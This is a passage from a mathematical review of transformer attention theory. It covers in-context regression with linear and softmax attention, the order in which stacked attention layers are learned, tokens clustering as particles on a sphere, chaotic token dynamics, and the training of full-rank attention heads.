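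Adding a nonlinear step removes this limit, but the number of examples needed depends on where the step is placed. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares a fixed nonlinear transformation of the inputs before attention with a trained nonlinear function after it. With the transformation first, learning a component of degree $p$ requires about $d^p$ examples in the prompt, so with $d = 100$ a quadratic component needs around 10,000. With the nonlinear function last, about $d$ examples are enough for all components at once if $f$ has some linear part, because attention then only has to estimate the direction $w$ and the trained function supplies the nonlinearity. Transforming the inputs first can still give lower error on familiar tasks when those are few and training prompts are plentiful.

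### The course of training

The theory of Lu and colleagues describes a trained model but not how training produces it. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) solved for the path that gradient descent takes with unlimited data and small starting weights. They keep the value weights separate and compare two kinds of attention head. One kind has a single matrix in place of the product of the query and key matrices, while the other keeps those two matrices separate.

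With merged query and key weights, the loss stays flat and then drops once. The prediction contains the product of a value weight and the query-key weights, so the gradient for each factor is proportional to the other. As long as both are tiny, both grow slowly. For inputs with no preferred direction, the layer predicts $\sigma \cdot \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$, and the multiplier $\sigma$ follows

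$$\sigma(s) = \frac{e^{s}}{\big(1 + \frac{1+d}{\ell}\big)(e^{s} - 1) + \sqrt d / w_0^2} ,$$

where $s$ is training time in suitable units and $w_0$ is the size of the starting weights. With $d = 4$, $\ell = 31$ and $w_0 = 0.01$, $\sigma$ is below 1% of its final value at $s = 5$, reaches half of it at $s = 9.8$ and 99% at $s = 14.4$. Starting weights ten times smaller delay the whole rise by 4.6. The final value is 0.86 and not 1, because an estimate from 31 examples is noisy and shrinking it lowers the average error.

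With separate query and key matrices of rank one, the loss drops in several steps. The heads learn one principal component each, one after another, starting with the component of largest variance. Principal components are directions in which the inputs vary independently of each other. In a simulation with $d = 4$, $\ell = 31$ and variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the formula gives successive loss levels of 1, 0.64, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.14, and the measured losses matched. The time to learn a component is inversely proportional to the square of its variance, so the last one takes about 16 times as long as the first. If training stops early, the network therefore performs regression on only the components with the largest variances. Both kinds of network eventually reach the same solution.

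When Zhang and colleagues added the softmax, they again found one drop in the loss with merged weights and several with separate ones. Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus until the loss decayed without them. The optimiser also affects when the heads learn. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) applies the same theory to an optimiser similar to Muon, which evens out the size of updates in different directions, and finds that all heads learn at the same time.

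Merging the matrices can also hurt performance when training data are limited. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) reports that separate matrices gave a lower test error than merged ones with fewer than $d^2$ training prompts, and nearly the same error with more.

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve the dynamics for a finite number of prompts. They fix the value matrix and merge the query and key matrices, which makes the prediction linear in the weights. Each independent direction in weight space then approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate set by the curvature of the loss, without an initial plateau like the one Zhang and colleagues found. In these models, in-context learning thus starts abruptly only if at least two layers of weights multiply each other.

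In Bai and Huang's main example, inputs have 10 entries, prompts have 100 examples, and every training prompt has its own task. With 10 training prompts for 110 weights, the training loss falls almost to zero while the test loss rises. With 100 prompts, both fall. Simulated gradient descent followed the predicted curves, and noisy Langevin training ended at the predicted errors for a range of sizes. The agreement is very good, but the formulas take the actual training prompts as input, including a matrix with 110 rows and columns, so they calculate the outcome for a particular data set and don't reduce it to a few order parameters. Bai and Huang caution that the change from memorisation to generalisation in their model is not strictly a phase transition, because all the sizes stay finite. They draw the boundary where the test error is about six times the training error.

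### Does leaving out the softmax matter?

For this task, there are good reasons to think that softmax and linear attention often give the same result. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Lambda$ and the score of input $x$ is $a \cdot x$, where $a$ depends on the query. Weighting a Gaussian distribution by $e^{a \cdot x}$ moves its mean from zero to $\Lambda a$. In an infinitely long prompt, a softmax head therefore outputs $w \cdot \Lambda a$, which linear attention can also compute. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves an equivalence of this kind. In a finite prompt, the equivalence requires scores small enough that a few examples don't receive most of the weight.

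Several softmax heads can imitate linear attention more directly. When scores are small, each softmax weight is close to $(1 + s_i - \bar s)/\ell$, where $\bar s$ is the average score. Subtracting the output of a second head with opposite scores leaves weights of about $2(s_i - \bar s)/\ell$, which is linear attention with the average score removed. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) found that trained softmax heads learn this pattern, with output weights that sum to zero, and approximate a corrected gradient step.

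The match is looser for classification. In *In-context classification* (2026), the theory of a simplified linear layer closely predicted the outputs of fully trained linear attention, but the outputs of softmax attention only resembled them and varied noticeably less. Regression also suits linear attention. *Context Collapse* (2026) defends using it partly because one linear head does at least as well on this task as two softmax heads. Linear attention does much worse on tasks that require finding one relevant token, such as single-location regression, so its success here doesn't justify dropping the softmax in general.

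### Regression prompts and language models

The training data may be a bigger problem than the missing softmax. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes two claims: that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, and that training on ordinary text produces such weights. Von Oswald and colleagues prove the first by construction, and their experiments show that training on regression prompts produces such weights. Neither result establishes the second claim, because ordinary text isn't a series of examples of one task.

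Shen and colleagues also looked for signs of gradient descent in the language model LLaMA-7B. Query and key matrices constructed to perform gradient descent would have more than 99.99% zeros at that model's size, and the real ones have far fewer. This is weak evidence, because only the product of the two matrices has to match the construction, and many dense matrices have a sparse product. In a stronger test, they gave the model the same eight labelled news items in ten different orders, and its output probabilities changed. A gradient step that uses all the examples together gives the same result in any order, so LLaMA-7B can't be doing exactly that. It could still be running an order-dependent variant of gradient descent, and Shen and colleagues call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

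Language models can also infer numerical rules without special training on regression. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 outperformed classical learning methods on certain nonlinear regression tasks, and another in which the results depended strongly on how the prompt presented the examples. These results don't show what method the models use, but a single linear attention layer could not have captured the nonlinear part of those rules. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) notes that language models solving arithmetic problems appear to rely on many memorised shortcuts instead of one general algorithm, and describes the mechanism of in-context learning as unsettled even for simple regression. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected gradient descent to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

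## Stacking attention layers

In a transformer, every layer after the first compares tokens that earlier layers have mixed. Theorists have solved two kinds of deep attention model. In the first, which has two or three layers, a learner has to recover the weights of every layer from examples. In the second, theorists fix the weights in advance and follow the tokens through as many layers as necessary.

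### Two layers as one function

Troiani and colleagues stack tied attention layers without positional encodings. In the simplest case, each layer has a single weight vector. The first layer projects each token onto its weights, $z_i = w_1 \cdot x_i/\sqrt d$, and turns the products $z_i z_j$ into an attention matrix $A^{(1)}$ with a softmax. Its output is

$$x'_i = c\,x_i + \sum_j A^{(1)}_{ij}\, x_j .$$

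The term $c\,x_i$ is a skip connection of strength $c$, which passes each token on alongside the attention output. The second layer compares the mixed tokens using its own weights $w_2$, and that layer's attention matrix is the model's output.

The mixed tokens still have $d$ entries, but they are combinations of the original ones, with coefficients from the small matrix $B = c I + A^{(1)}$. The second layer's projections are therefore the same combinations of $u_j = w_2 \cdot x_j/\sqrt d$, and the output is

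$$A^{(2)}_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big( (Bu)_i\,(Bu)_j \big).$$

With two tokens, four numbers per sentence determine it: two $z$'s and two $u$'s.

For example, let $c = 1$, $z = (1, -1)$ and $u = (1, 0.5)$. In the first layer, each token gives itself a weight of 0.88 and the other 0.12, so the first mixed token is $1.88\,x_1 + 0.12\,x_2$. The second layer's projections are then 1.94 and 1.06, and the first token gives itself a weight of 0.85. If the first layer had spread its attention evenly, that weight would have been 0.71. The output thus contains information about $w_1$ only through its effect on the second layer's scores.

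A third layer would multiply $B$ by another $2 \times 2$ matrix. Every layer outputs the original tokens, remixed by a small matrix that depends only on their projections. A deep attention network is therefore a sequence multi-index model, the general class Cui introduced, with one more direction to learn for each rank-one layer. The same rewriting works with several heads and with separate query and key weights. It fails with feed-forward layers between the attention layers, because feed-forward layers apply a nonlinear function to the token vectors, so the results are no longer mixtures of the original tokens.

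### When a layer becomes learnable

The learner is again given everything about the teacher except its weights. As in the single-layer model, reversing the sign of $w_1$ or $w_2$ leaves the output unchanged, so an overlap of zero with the teacher always solves the equations. The weak-recovery threshold is the value of $\alpha$ at which this uninformative solution becomes unstable and a tiny overlap grows instead of shrinking to zero, as a small magnetisation grows in the magnet above $\beta = 1$.

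The threshold is easy to calculate for a single layer and two tokens. The attention matrix then reveals both projections of a sentence, up to a shared sign. If the overlap $q$ is small, each round of GAMP, the message-passing algorithm behind the single-layer theory, multiplies it by

$$\alpha\; \mathbb{E} \sum_{i,j} (z_i z_j - \delta_{ij})^2 = \alpha\,(2 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 6\alpha ,$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.1$, an overlap of 0.01 shrinks to 0.006 and then to 0.0036. At $\alpha = 0.2$ it grows to 0.012 and then to 0.0144. The threshold is $\alpha = 1/6$, or about 0.17.

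With two layers and $c = 1$, Troiani and colleagues find two thresholds in $\alpha$. Below $\alpha \approx 0.14$, the learner recovers neither layer and predicts no better than chance. Above it, the learner begins to recover the second layer, but it recovers the first only above $\alpha \approx 0.79$. For tokens of dimension 1,000, these thresholds correspond to about 140 and 790 sentences. The prediction error falls after each threshold, and the two stages remain over a wide range of skip strengths.

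The second layer's threshold looks slightly too low. Not knowing the first layer can only reduce the information a sentence gives about $w_2$, so by the formula above the threshold should be at least 1/6. This doesn't change the order of the layers, because the gap between their thresholds is far larger than this discrepancy.

Learning $w_2$ before $w_1$ makes sense because $w_2$ acts directly on the output, while $w_1$ only changes which mixtures the second layer compares. Without any estimate of $w_2$, there is hardly any way to predict how a change in the mixtures would affect the output. Once the learner has a partial estimate of $w_2$, the remaining errors contain usable information about $w_1$.

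GAMP runs at $d = 1000$ agreed with the predicted overlaps. Starting the algorithm with a strong hint about the weights didn't change its final result, which suggests that it wasn't missing a better solution. GAMP is also provably optimal among first-order methods, which include gradient descent, so gradient descent can't improve on these thresholds with the same data.

### Three layers, training time and real questions

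With three layers, the learner again recovers the last one first. The other two seem to share a threshold, and their overlaps grow at about the same rate. Troiani and colleagues conjecture that, with any number of layers, the learner recovers the last layer first and then all the earlier ones together.

The argument takes the limit of very many layers and strong skip connections, where each layer changes the tokens only slightly. Applying two small changes in succession, $(I + \epsilon A)(I + \epsilon A')$, gives $I + \epsilon(A + A')$ plus a negligible term, so the changes add and all layers before the last are interchangeable. The shared threshold was found numerically in a three-layer network with $c = 1$, which is far from this limit, so the argument makes it plausible but doesn't explain it.

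The layers are also learned one after another within a single run. At $\alpha = 1.2$, GAMP learned the second layer within a few rounds and began learning the first after about ten, when the second was almost perfect. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small batch of examples at a time, followed the same order in eight runs at $d = 500$. Those runs used 7,500 sentences, or $\alpha = 15$, about 19 times the threshold for the first layer, so they support the predicted order but don't test the thresholds. No theory yet describes the path of gradient descent in this deep model. *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* provides one for a single layer and proves that positional encodings can speed up learning there.

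Troiani and colleagues ran a test on real text with TREC, a collection of questions that a network has to classify by what they ask about. They converted the words into vectors with the pretrained language model BERT and trained two attention layers and a fully connected output layer for 40 passes over the data. One attention layer again approached its final weights well before the other, but this time the first layer was faster. Earlier work on other networks had also found that layers close to the input converge faster.

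The layers did learn at different times, but not in the predicted order. A difference in timing is a fairly weak prediction, because two layers with different jobs would rarely converge at exactly the same moment. With no teacher to compare against, the researchers instead tracked how similar each layer's weights were to their own final values, and a layer that hardly moves scores high on this measure from the start. They also did not vary the amount of data, so the experiment did not test for thresholds in $\alpha$.

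The reversal could have several causes. In the toy model, the last attention matrix is the output, whereas the TREC network has a trained output layer after its last attention layer. BERT's vectors also already contain information about the surrounding words, while the toy model's tokens are independent Gaussian vectors. Troiani and colleagues leave open which factors determine the order.

### Why repeated attention gathers tokens together

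The other approach to depth has nothing to learn. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat tokens as particles that move on a sphere. The sphere stands for layer normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales every token vector to a standard length. The layer number becomes a continuous time $t$, and each token moves according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j , \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}}{\sum_l e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_l}} .$$

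The projection $P_i$ removes the part of the update that would change the token's length. The query, key and value matrices are all the identity, and $\beta$ sets the scale of the scores. A layer that adds the full attention output to each token corresponds to roughly one unit of time.

Every token moves towards a weighted average of all tokens, and similar tokens have the largest weights. As two tokens approach each other, their mutual weights rise. The clearest case is $n$ tokens that all start at right angles to one another, as random vectors in high dimension nearly do. By symmetry, every pair keeps the same cosine similarity $\gamma$, which follows

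$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = \frac{2\,(1-\gamma)\,\big((n-1)\gamma + 1\big)}{(n-1) + e^{\beta(1-\gamma)}} .$$

The right-hand side is positive until $\gamma = 1$, when all the tokens coincide. For 32 tokens, $\gamma$ takes 2.9 units of time to reach 0.9 at $\beta = 1$ and about 176 at $\beta = 9$. Sharper attention slows the collapse because each token attends mostly to itself.

The same outcome occurs in three or more dimensions for any $\beta$ and almost any starting positions. The sum of $e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}$ over all pairs acts as an energy that never decreases and is largest when all tokens are at one point. Every other stationary arrangement is a saddle point, which the tokens reach only from exceptional starting positions.

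This behaviour depends on the value matrix. With $-I$ in place of the identity, tokens repel each other and the energy falls. But clusters also formed in simulations with random query, key and value matrices. Geshkovski and colleagues also saw clustering in a trained model when they passed a paragraph from Wikipedia through ALBERT, a language model that resembles the toy model more than most because it uses the same weights in every layer. The similarities between its tokens moved towards 1 over 24 layers, and moved closer still when they extended the model to 48. They tested only one paragraph in one unusual model, so the result illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

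### How long separate clusters last

If all tokens became identical, the network would lose everything that distinguishes one word from another. But simulations show an intermediate stage in which tokens form several clusters that barely move. Suppose two equally large clusters sit at right angles. Each token gives the other cluster a total weight of $1/(1+e^{\beta})$, which is 0.018 at $\beta = 4$ and 0.0001 at $\beta = 9$. The rest of the weight goes to the token's own cluster, which doesn't move the token because it pulls in the direction the token already points.

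Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, turn this into a theorem. Suppose every token has a cosine similarity of at least $1-\epsilon$ with the centre of its group, and at most $\rho$ with tokens near other groups. If the groups are tight and far enough apart for the given $\beta$, they stay separate for at least

$$\frac{\epsilon}{n}\, e^{(1-\rho)\beta}$$

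units of time. For ten tokens with $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $\beta = 20$, that is about 66,000 units. Physicists call such a long-lived but temporary state metastable.

In one simulation, five tokens on a circle at $\beta = 4$ formed two clusters by about $t = 9$. The clusters stayed nearly in place until about $t = 356$ and then merged quickly. The theorem doesn't cover this case because $\beta = 4$ is too small, so metastability appears to be more common than the theorem guarantees. Metastability also occurs with a causal mask. In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024), 200 tokens formed seven clusters by $t = 150$, and these persisted until at least $t = 500$.

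For large $\beta$, the closest pair of clusters merges while the others barely move, then the next closest pair merges, and so on. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) reviews these results and two calculations of how many clusters form initially. Both give about $\sqrt\beta$ clusters, apart from logarithmic factors, though one covers only tokens on a line. Real models have at most a few hundred layers, so the temporary clusters are probably more relevant to them than the final collapse.

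### Skip connections and feed-forward layers

The particle model includes a skip connection, since each layer makes only a small change to the tokens. Without one, the tokens collapse much faster. As Giorlandino and Goldt recount, Dong and colleagues showed in 2021 that in networks made only of attention layers, the differences between tokens shrink doubly exponentially with depth.

Giorlandino and Goldt calculate how strong the skip connection must be in a network with random starting weights. When attention is nearly even and the value matrices preserve lengths on average, their equations imply that each attention layer multiplies the gap $1-\rho$ by

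$$\frac{c^2}{c^2 + \rho} ,$$

where $\rho$ is now the average cosine similarity between tokens. With $c = 1$, the gap eventually halves at every layer, and after 60 layers nothing measurable remains. With $c = 10$, at least 55% of it survives 60 layers. The minimum strength therefore depends on the depth. Their full theory also includes feed-forward layers, and it closely predicted the similarities they measured in an untrained BERT network.

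The position of the normalisation step also affects how fast the gap shrinks. Rigollet compares two common designs using tokens at equal angles to one another. If normalisation follows the skip connection, the gap shrinks like $e^{-2t}$. If it acts only on the input to attention, as in most current language models, the gap shrinks like $1/t^2$. The slower rate arises because the token vectors keep growing, so an update of the same size turns them less and less.

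A collapsed network can be hard to repair. *Force without transmission* (2026) weakened the skip connections of small transformers until their tokens all pointed in the same direction, then continued training with extra loss terms that penalised the collapse. Neither of the two terms tested reversed it, even though the push from one of them does not fade at the collapsed state.

A feed-forward layer moves each token in a direction that depends on that token's current position, not on the other tokens. Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026), in *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics*, prove that a strong enough feed-forward layer can bring almost any set of tokens to a chosen point, whatever the attention matrices. The attention output is a weighted average of value vectors, so its length never exceeds $\|V\|$, the largest factor by which the value matrix stretches a vector.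 A feed-forward push stronger than $\|V\|$ everywhere outside the target region therefore always overcomes attention. If the push is always weaker than $\|V\|$, there are attention matrices that no such feed-forward layer can overcome.

The same construction can send tokens to several chosen points, which keeps groups apart. It relies on a specially designed activation function, and the theorem doesn't show that training leads feed-forward layers to behave this way, only that they can. In deployed models, Maranzatto and colleagues found layers whose push exceeds the threshold in some regions and later layers whose push stays below it, so neither attention nor the feed-forward part dominates throughout.

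Adding feed-forward layers does not generally remove clustering, either. *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (2026) shows that they change where tokens can come to rest. Even where attention alone would let tokens rest in a continuous spread, with feed-forward layers they typically rest at isolated points or in similarly concentrated sets.

### Tokens that never settle

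The energy argument requires the product of the query and key matrices to be symmetric and equal to the value matrix. Tying the query and key weights ensures the symmetry but not the equality, and ordinary training enforces neither. Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, examines what can happen without these conditions, using three tokens on an ellipse, which a change of coordinates turns into a circle.

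If the value matrix rotates every direction, tokens that coincide circle together forever. Mireles James proves this and calculates whether nearby tokens join them. With

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -2.3 \\ 2.3 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

they do, so the tokens still cluster, but the cluster completes a circuit every 2.7 units of time. Replacing 0.2 with −0.05 makes the common orbit unstable, and the tokens can then follow much more complicated paths.

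In simulations of this second system at $\beta = 1.25$, tiny differences in the starting positions grow exponentially, which is a sign of chaos. The growth rate, or largest Lyapunov exponent, is about 0.11, so a small difference becomes ten times larger about every 21 units of time. This is strong numerical evidence of chaos, though Mireles James stresses that it is not a proof.

Larger systems can be chaotic in more directions at once. Mireles James coupled 20 of these three-token groups through a second attention head with a strength of 0.1. Of the system's 60 exponents, 26 exceeded 0.01, compared with 20 when the groups were uncoupled. The type of coupling also matters. At a strength of 0.1, two groups that shared one softmax became periodic, but they stayed chaotic when attention within and between groups used separate softmax heads. At a strength of 0.001, these results were reversed.

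These examples show that repeated attention does not always make tokens cluster at a fixed point. The value matrix plays a large part in the examples. When the value matrix is the identity, Geshkovski and colleagues' 2023 results guarantee that tokens starting in the same half of the sphere converge to one point, for any query and key matrices.

The 60-token simulation does not establish whether chaos matters in a language model. It applied the same weights throughout and ran for 18,000 units of time, while GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with its own weights. Mireles James speculates that chaotic stretching and folding might help a transformer give the same word different representations in different contexts, but did not look for this behavior in a trained model.

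## Full-rank weights and the course of training

A low-rank attention head compares words along only a few directions. Attention-indexed models remove this restriction by letting the rank grow in proportion to the token dimension $d$. Theorists have also used these models to follow training from an initialization that contains no information about the teacher, whereas Cui and colleagues had to start most of their runs near the minima they wanted to study.

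### Counting the unknowns

Boncoraglio and colleagues define the score between tokens $a$ and $b$ as

$$h_{ab} = \frac{x_a^\top S\, x_b - \delta_{ab}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,S}{\sqrt d}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{\sqrt{rd}}\, W W^\top ,$$

where $W$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns of independent Gaussian numbers. The trace $\mathrm{Tr}\,S$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $S$, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Subtracting it removes the average score of a token with itself, which would otherwise grow without limit. The teacher applies a softmax to these scores and outputs the attention matrix.

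If $d = 1{,}000$, a full-rank $S$ has about 500,000 independent entries, because it is symmetric, compared with 1,000 unknowns for a rank-one teacher. A sentence with two tokens has three different scores, but the softmax depends only on the differences between them. For example, attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27 mean that two scores differ by $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$. Each sentence therefore supplies two numbers, so determining all the entries takes about 250,000 sentences, or $d^2/4$.

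The exact calculation agrees with this count. For sentences of $T$ tokens and rank $r \le d$, the best possible learner recovers $S$ perfectly once the number of sentences exceeds

$$\frac{r d - r^2/2}{T(T+1)/2 - 1} .$$

The numerator is the number of unknowns in a symmetric matrix of rank $r$. The denominator is the number of scores minus one, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output. Longer sentences contain more token pairs, so the full-rank threshold falls to about 9,300 sentences when each has ten tokens. The theory requires $T$ to be much smaller than $d$.

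### The best possible learner

The learner in this calculation again has all information about the teacher except its weights. Neither the tokens nor the teacher's weights favour any direction in token space, so the error depends on $S$ only through its spectrum (the distribution of its eigenvalues).

Boncoraglio and colleagues show that learning from the sentences is equivalent to removing noise from a matrix. The data are as informative as a single look at $S + \sqrt{\Delta}\,Z$, where $Z$ is a random symmetric matrix and the noise level is

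$$\Delta = \frac{\text{current error}}{\alpha\,(T^2 + T - 2)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{d^2} .$$

A better estimate of $S$ lowers the noise, which allows a still better estimate, until the two values agree. The optimal way to remove the noise keeps the eigenvectors of the noisy matrix and corrects each eigenvalue by an amount that depends on all the others. In each round, the matching message-passing algorithm combines the sentences into one noisy $d \times d$ matrix and then corrects its eigenvalues. Its errors at $d = 100$ agreed with the theory.

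The scale of the softmax scores does not affect the best achievable error, because the learner can undo any known finite scale. If the teacher instead outputs only which token has the highest score in each row, the learner does not see how far apart the scores are, so no finite $\alpha$ gives perfect recovery, and the error shrinks roughly like $1/\alpha$. When the rank is small compared with $d$, this harder task also has a weak-recovery threshold, at $n = 0.563\,dr$ for two tokens. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $r = 10$, the learner needs more than about 5,600 sentences to do better than it would with none.

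Training with Adam gave a higher error than the optimum, but averaging the matrices learned from many starting points brought it close. Both methods seemed to reach zero error at the predicted threshold, which Boncoraglio and colleagues describe as a familiar but unexplained pattern in such models. Their formulas rely on the replica method. In principle the formulas also cover several layers, but evaluating them in that case requires removing noise from several correlated matrices at once, which is an unsolved problem.

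### What a trained head learns

A real network has no access to the distribution that produced the teacher. Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, therefore calculated what the same kind of head learns when it minimises a squared error plus a penalty $\lambda \|W\|^2$. Up to a rotation that leaves the spectrum alone, the learned score matrix is

$$\eta\,\big[\, S_\star + \delta Z - \epsilon I \,\big]_+ ,$$

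where $S_\star$ is the teacher's matrix and the bracket sets negative eigenvalues to zero. Limited data add noise of size $\delta$, the penalty subtracts $\epsilon$ from every eigenvalue, and $\eta$ rescales the result.

Suppose $\delta = 1$, $\epsilon = 1.5$, and the teacher has three nonzero eigenvalues, 3, 1.5 and 0.5. The noise alone would produce a band of eigenvalues from −2 to 2. By a standard result on random matrices, a teacher eigenvalue $s$ larger than $\delta$ produces an outlier at $s + \delta^2/s$. The first two therefore appear at 3.33 and 2.17, while the third stays inside the band. After the subtraction, the learned matrix has outliers at 1.83 and 0.67 and a remnant of the noise between 0 and 0.5. The outliers correspond to features the head has learned, and the remnant is overfitting. More data reduce $\delta$, so the head can learn weaker features.

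The subtraction comes from writing $S$ as the product $WW^\top$. The sum of the squared entries of $W$ equals the trace of $S$, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, so the penalty grows linearly with each eigenvalue. Fitting an observed eigenvalue $o$ then means minimising $\frac12(s-o)^2 + \epsilon s$, which gives $s = o - \epsilon$, or zero if that is negative. A penalty on the squared entries of $S$ would instead grow with $s^2$ and shrink every eigenvalue by the same proportion. With observed values of 3, 1 and 0.4, the first penalty at $\epsilon = 0.5$ leaves 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The second might leave 2, 0.67 and 0.27, which keeps the weakest direction although it may be noise. Penalising $W$ therefore favours low rank without an explicit constraint, and beyond a certain width, extra columns in $W$ do not change the error.

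In a test with a teacher of rank $0.05d$ and noisy scores, the factorised head had a clearly lower test error than direct training of $S$ at every amount of data, even with the best penalty for each. For a rank $r$ far below $d$, the factorised head needs on the order of $dr$ examples instead of $d^2$. Part of this advantage may arise because $WW^\top$ cannot have negative eigenvalues. Neither can the teacher in this test, but direct training has to learn that from data. The advantage that *Spin glass model of in-context learning* found for separate matrices in linear attention was likewise limited to scarce data.

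For a noiseless teacher and a vanishing penalty, *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* also gives the number of examples at which training recovers the teacher exactly. With $d = 1{,}000$ and two tokens, the formulas yield these thresholds:

| Teacher's rank | Best possible learner | Trained factorised head |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24,000 | 46,000 |
| 500 | 188,000 | 211,000 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |

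A low-rank bias therefore gives much of the benefit of knowing the exact rank, though at rank 50 it still requires nearly twice as much data.

If the teacher's $i$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $i^{-\gamma}$, the head learns features from strongest to weakest. Each feature emerges from the noise separately, but together they make the test error fall as a smooth power law. With a weak penalty and far fewer than $d^2$ examples, the excess over the final error falls like $(n/d)^{-1 + 1/(2\gamma)}$. For $\gamma = 0.75$ the exponent is $-1/3$, so eight times as much data halves the excess.

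Simulations with Adam matched the predicted errors and spectra at dimensions from 100 to 400, which suggests that bad local minima are not a serious obstacle in this model. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* presents its main formulas as claims with a proof sketch. The power-law results also assume that the equations stay valid when $n$ does not grow like $d^2$.

### A simple loss with a complicated path

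In September 2026, Xu and colleagues published a theory of how such weights change during training. At each step, the network sees one new random sentence and adjusts its weights slightly, which is called online stochastic gradient descent. The loss averaged over all possible sentences turns out to be simple, because the scores are Gaussian at extensive rank. For one tied student $S$ and teacher $S_\star$, the average loss depends on just three numbers:

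$$\tfrac1d \mathrm{Tr}\,S^2, \qquad \tfrac1d \mathrm{Tr}\,S S_\star, \qquad \tfrac1d \mathrm{Tr}\,S_\star^2 .$$

These are second moments, because each contains a product of two matrices. The theorem requires that no single direction dominates the matrices. It also applies to attention networks with several layers and heads, which have a longer but still finite list of traces.

One might expect the same three numbers to describe training. They do if gradient descent acts on $S$ directly. They don't if it acts on $W$, as the simplest case shows, with a single token, no softmax and a squared error. Direct training moves $S$ straight towards $S_\star$, at a rate proportional to $S_\star - S$. With $S = WW^\top$, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by $W$, and the product changes as

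$$\frac{dS}{dt} = 2\,(S S_\star + S_\star S) - 4 S^2 .$$

Every term now contains one more matrix than before. Multiplying by $S_\star$ and taking the trace gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac1d \mathrm{Tr}\,S S_\star = \tfrac4d \big( \mathrm{Tr}\,S S_\star^2 - \mathrm{Tr}\,S^2 S_\star \big) .$$

The change in a second moment thus depends on third moments. By the same calculation, the change in a third moment depends on fourth moments, and so on without end.

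The missing information affects how the loss changes during training. If the teacher is the identity matrix, each eigenvalue of the student evolves separately, following $d\lambda/dt = 4\lambda - 4\lambda^2$. Suppose one student has eigenvalues of 0 and 2 in equal numbers, and another has 80% of its eigenvalues at 0.5 and 20% at 3. Both have a mean eigenvalue of 1 and a mean square of 2, so all three numbers are the same for both, and so is the initial loss. The second student's loss initially falls 2.5 times as fast. It also falls to zero eventually, because all its eigenvalues move to 1, while the first student's zero eigenvalues stay at 0, leaving half of its original loss.

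Adding a fourth or fifth number to the list would not fix the problem in general. In this example, the path of the average eigenvalue over time determines the whole initial spectrum. Xu and colleagues use this to prove that no fixed, finite set of numbers can reproduce every possible path. Low-rank models don't have this problem, because a few overlaps determine both their loss and the course of their training.

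The infinite list can still be used by setting all moments above some order $M$ to zero, and the resulting error in the lower moments shrinks exponentially as $M$ grows. In simulations with $d = 400$, two tokens and a softmax, the predictions came closer to the measured path as $M$ increased. The proof that a single error bound holds for all training times assumes strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero and has the same effect as the penalty on $W$.

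### Leaving an uninformed start

When training starts from random weights, the student is unrelated to the teacher. The raw overlap $\frac1d \mathrm{Tr}\,SS_\star$ is a poor measure of their similarity when the weights are tied. If both matrices have a mean eigenvalue of 1, their overlap is already 1 at the start because both contain a multiple of the identity. Xu and colleagues subtract this part and call the remainder the structural overlap.

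Direct optimisation of $S$ may leave the structural overlap at zero. Suppose a single token produces a score $z$, and both networks output $z^2 - 1$. If the student's random scores are independent of the teacher's, they are as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one. The gradients from these cases cancel on average, so the average loss has no slope in the direction of the teacher. Xu and colleagues prove that if this slope is zero for every uninformed student, direct training remains uninformed for at least the order of $d^2 \log d$ examples.

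Tied weights avoid the trap. The eigenvalues of $WW^\top$ cannot be negative, so their average $\bar t$ is positive from the beginning. A token vector that happens to be long therefore raises the student's score and the teacher's score together, and this small correlation distinguishes the right sign from the wrong one. The structural overlap $p$ starts to grow at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -2\, g\, \bar t\, p_\star ,$$

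where $p_\star$ is the strength of the teacher's own structure and $g$ is the slope of the average loss with respect to the overlap. If $g$ is not zero, the student recovers part of the teacher after a number of examples of order $d^2 \log d$. For $d = 1{,}000$, that expression is about 7 million, though the theory leaves the constant in front open. The logarithm comes from the largest step size that the theorem allows.

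Separate query and key matrices, $S = UV^\top$, have no guaranteed positive average eigenvalue. Their training instead has two speeds. The mean score, $\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\mathrm{Tr}\,UV^\top$, changes about $d$ times as fast as the overlaps, so it settles at a value that lowers the loss while the overlaps stand almost still. Only then can the overlaps grow. For a single token and a squared error, they grow if

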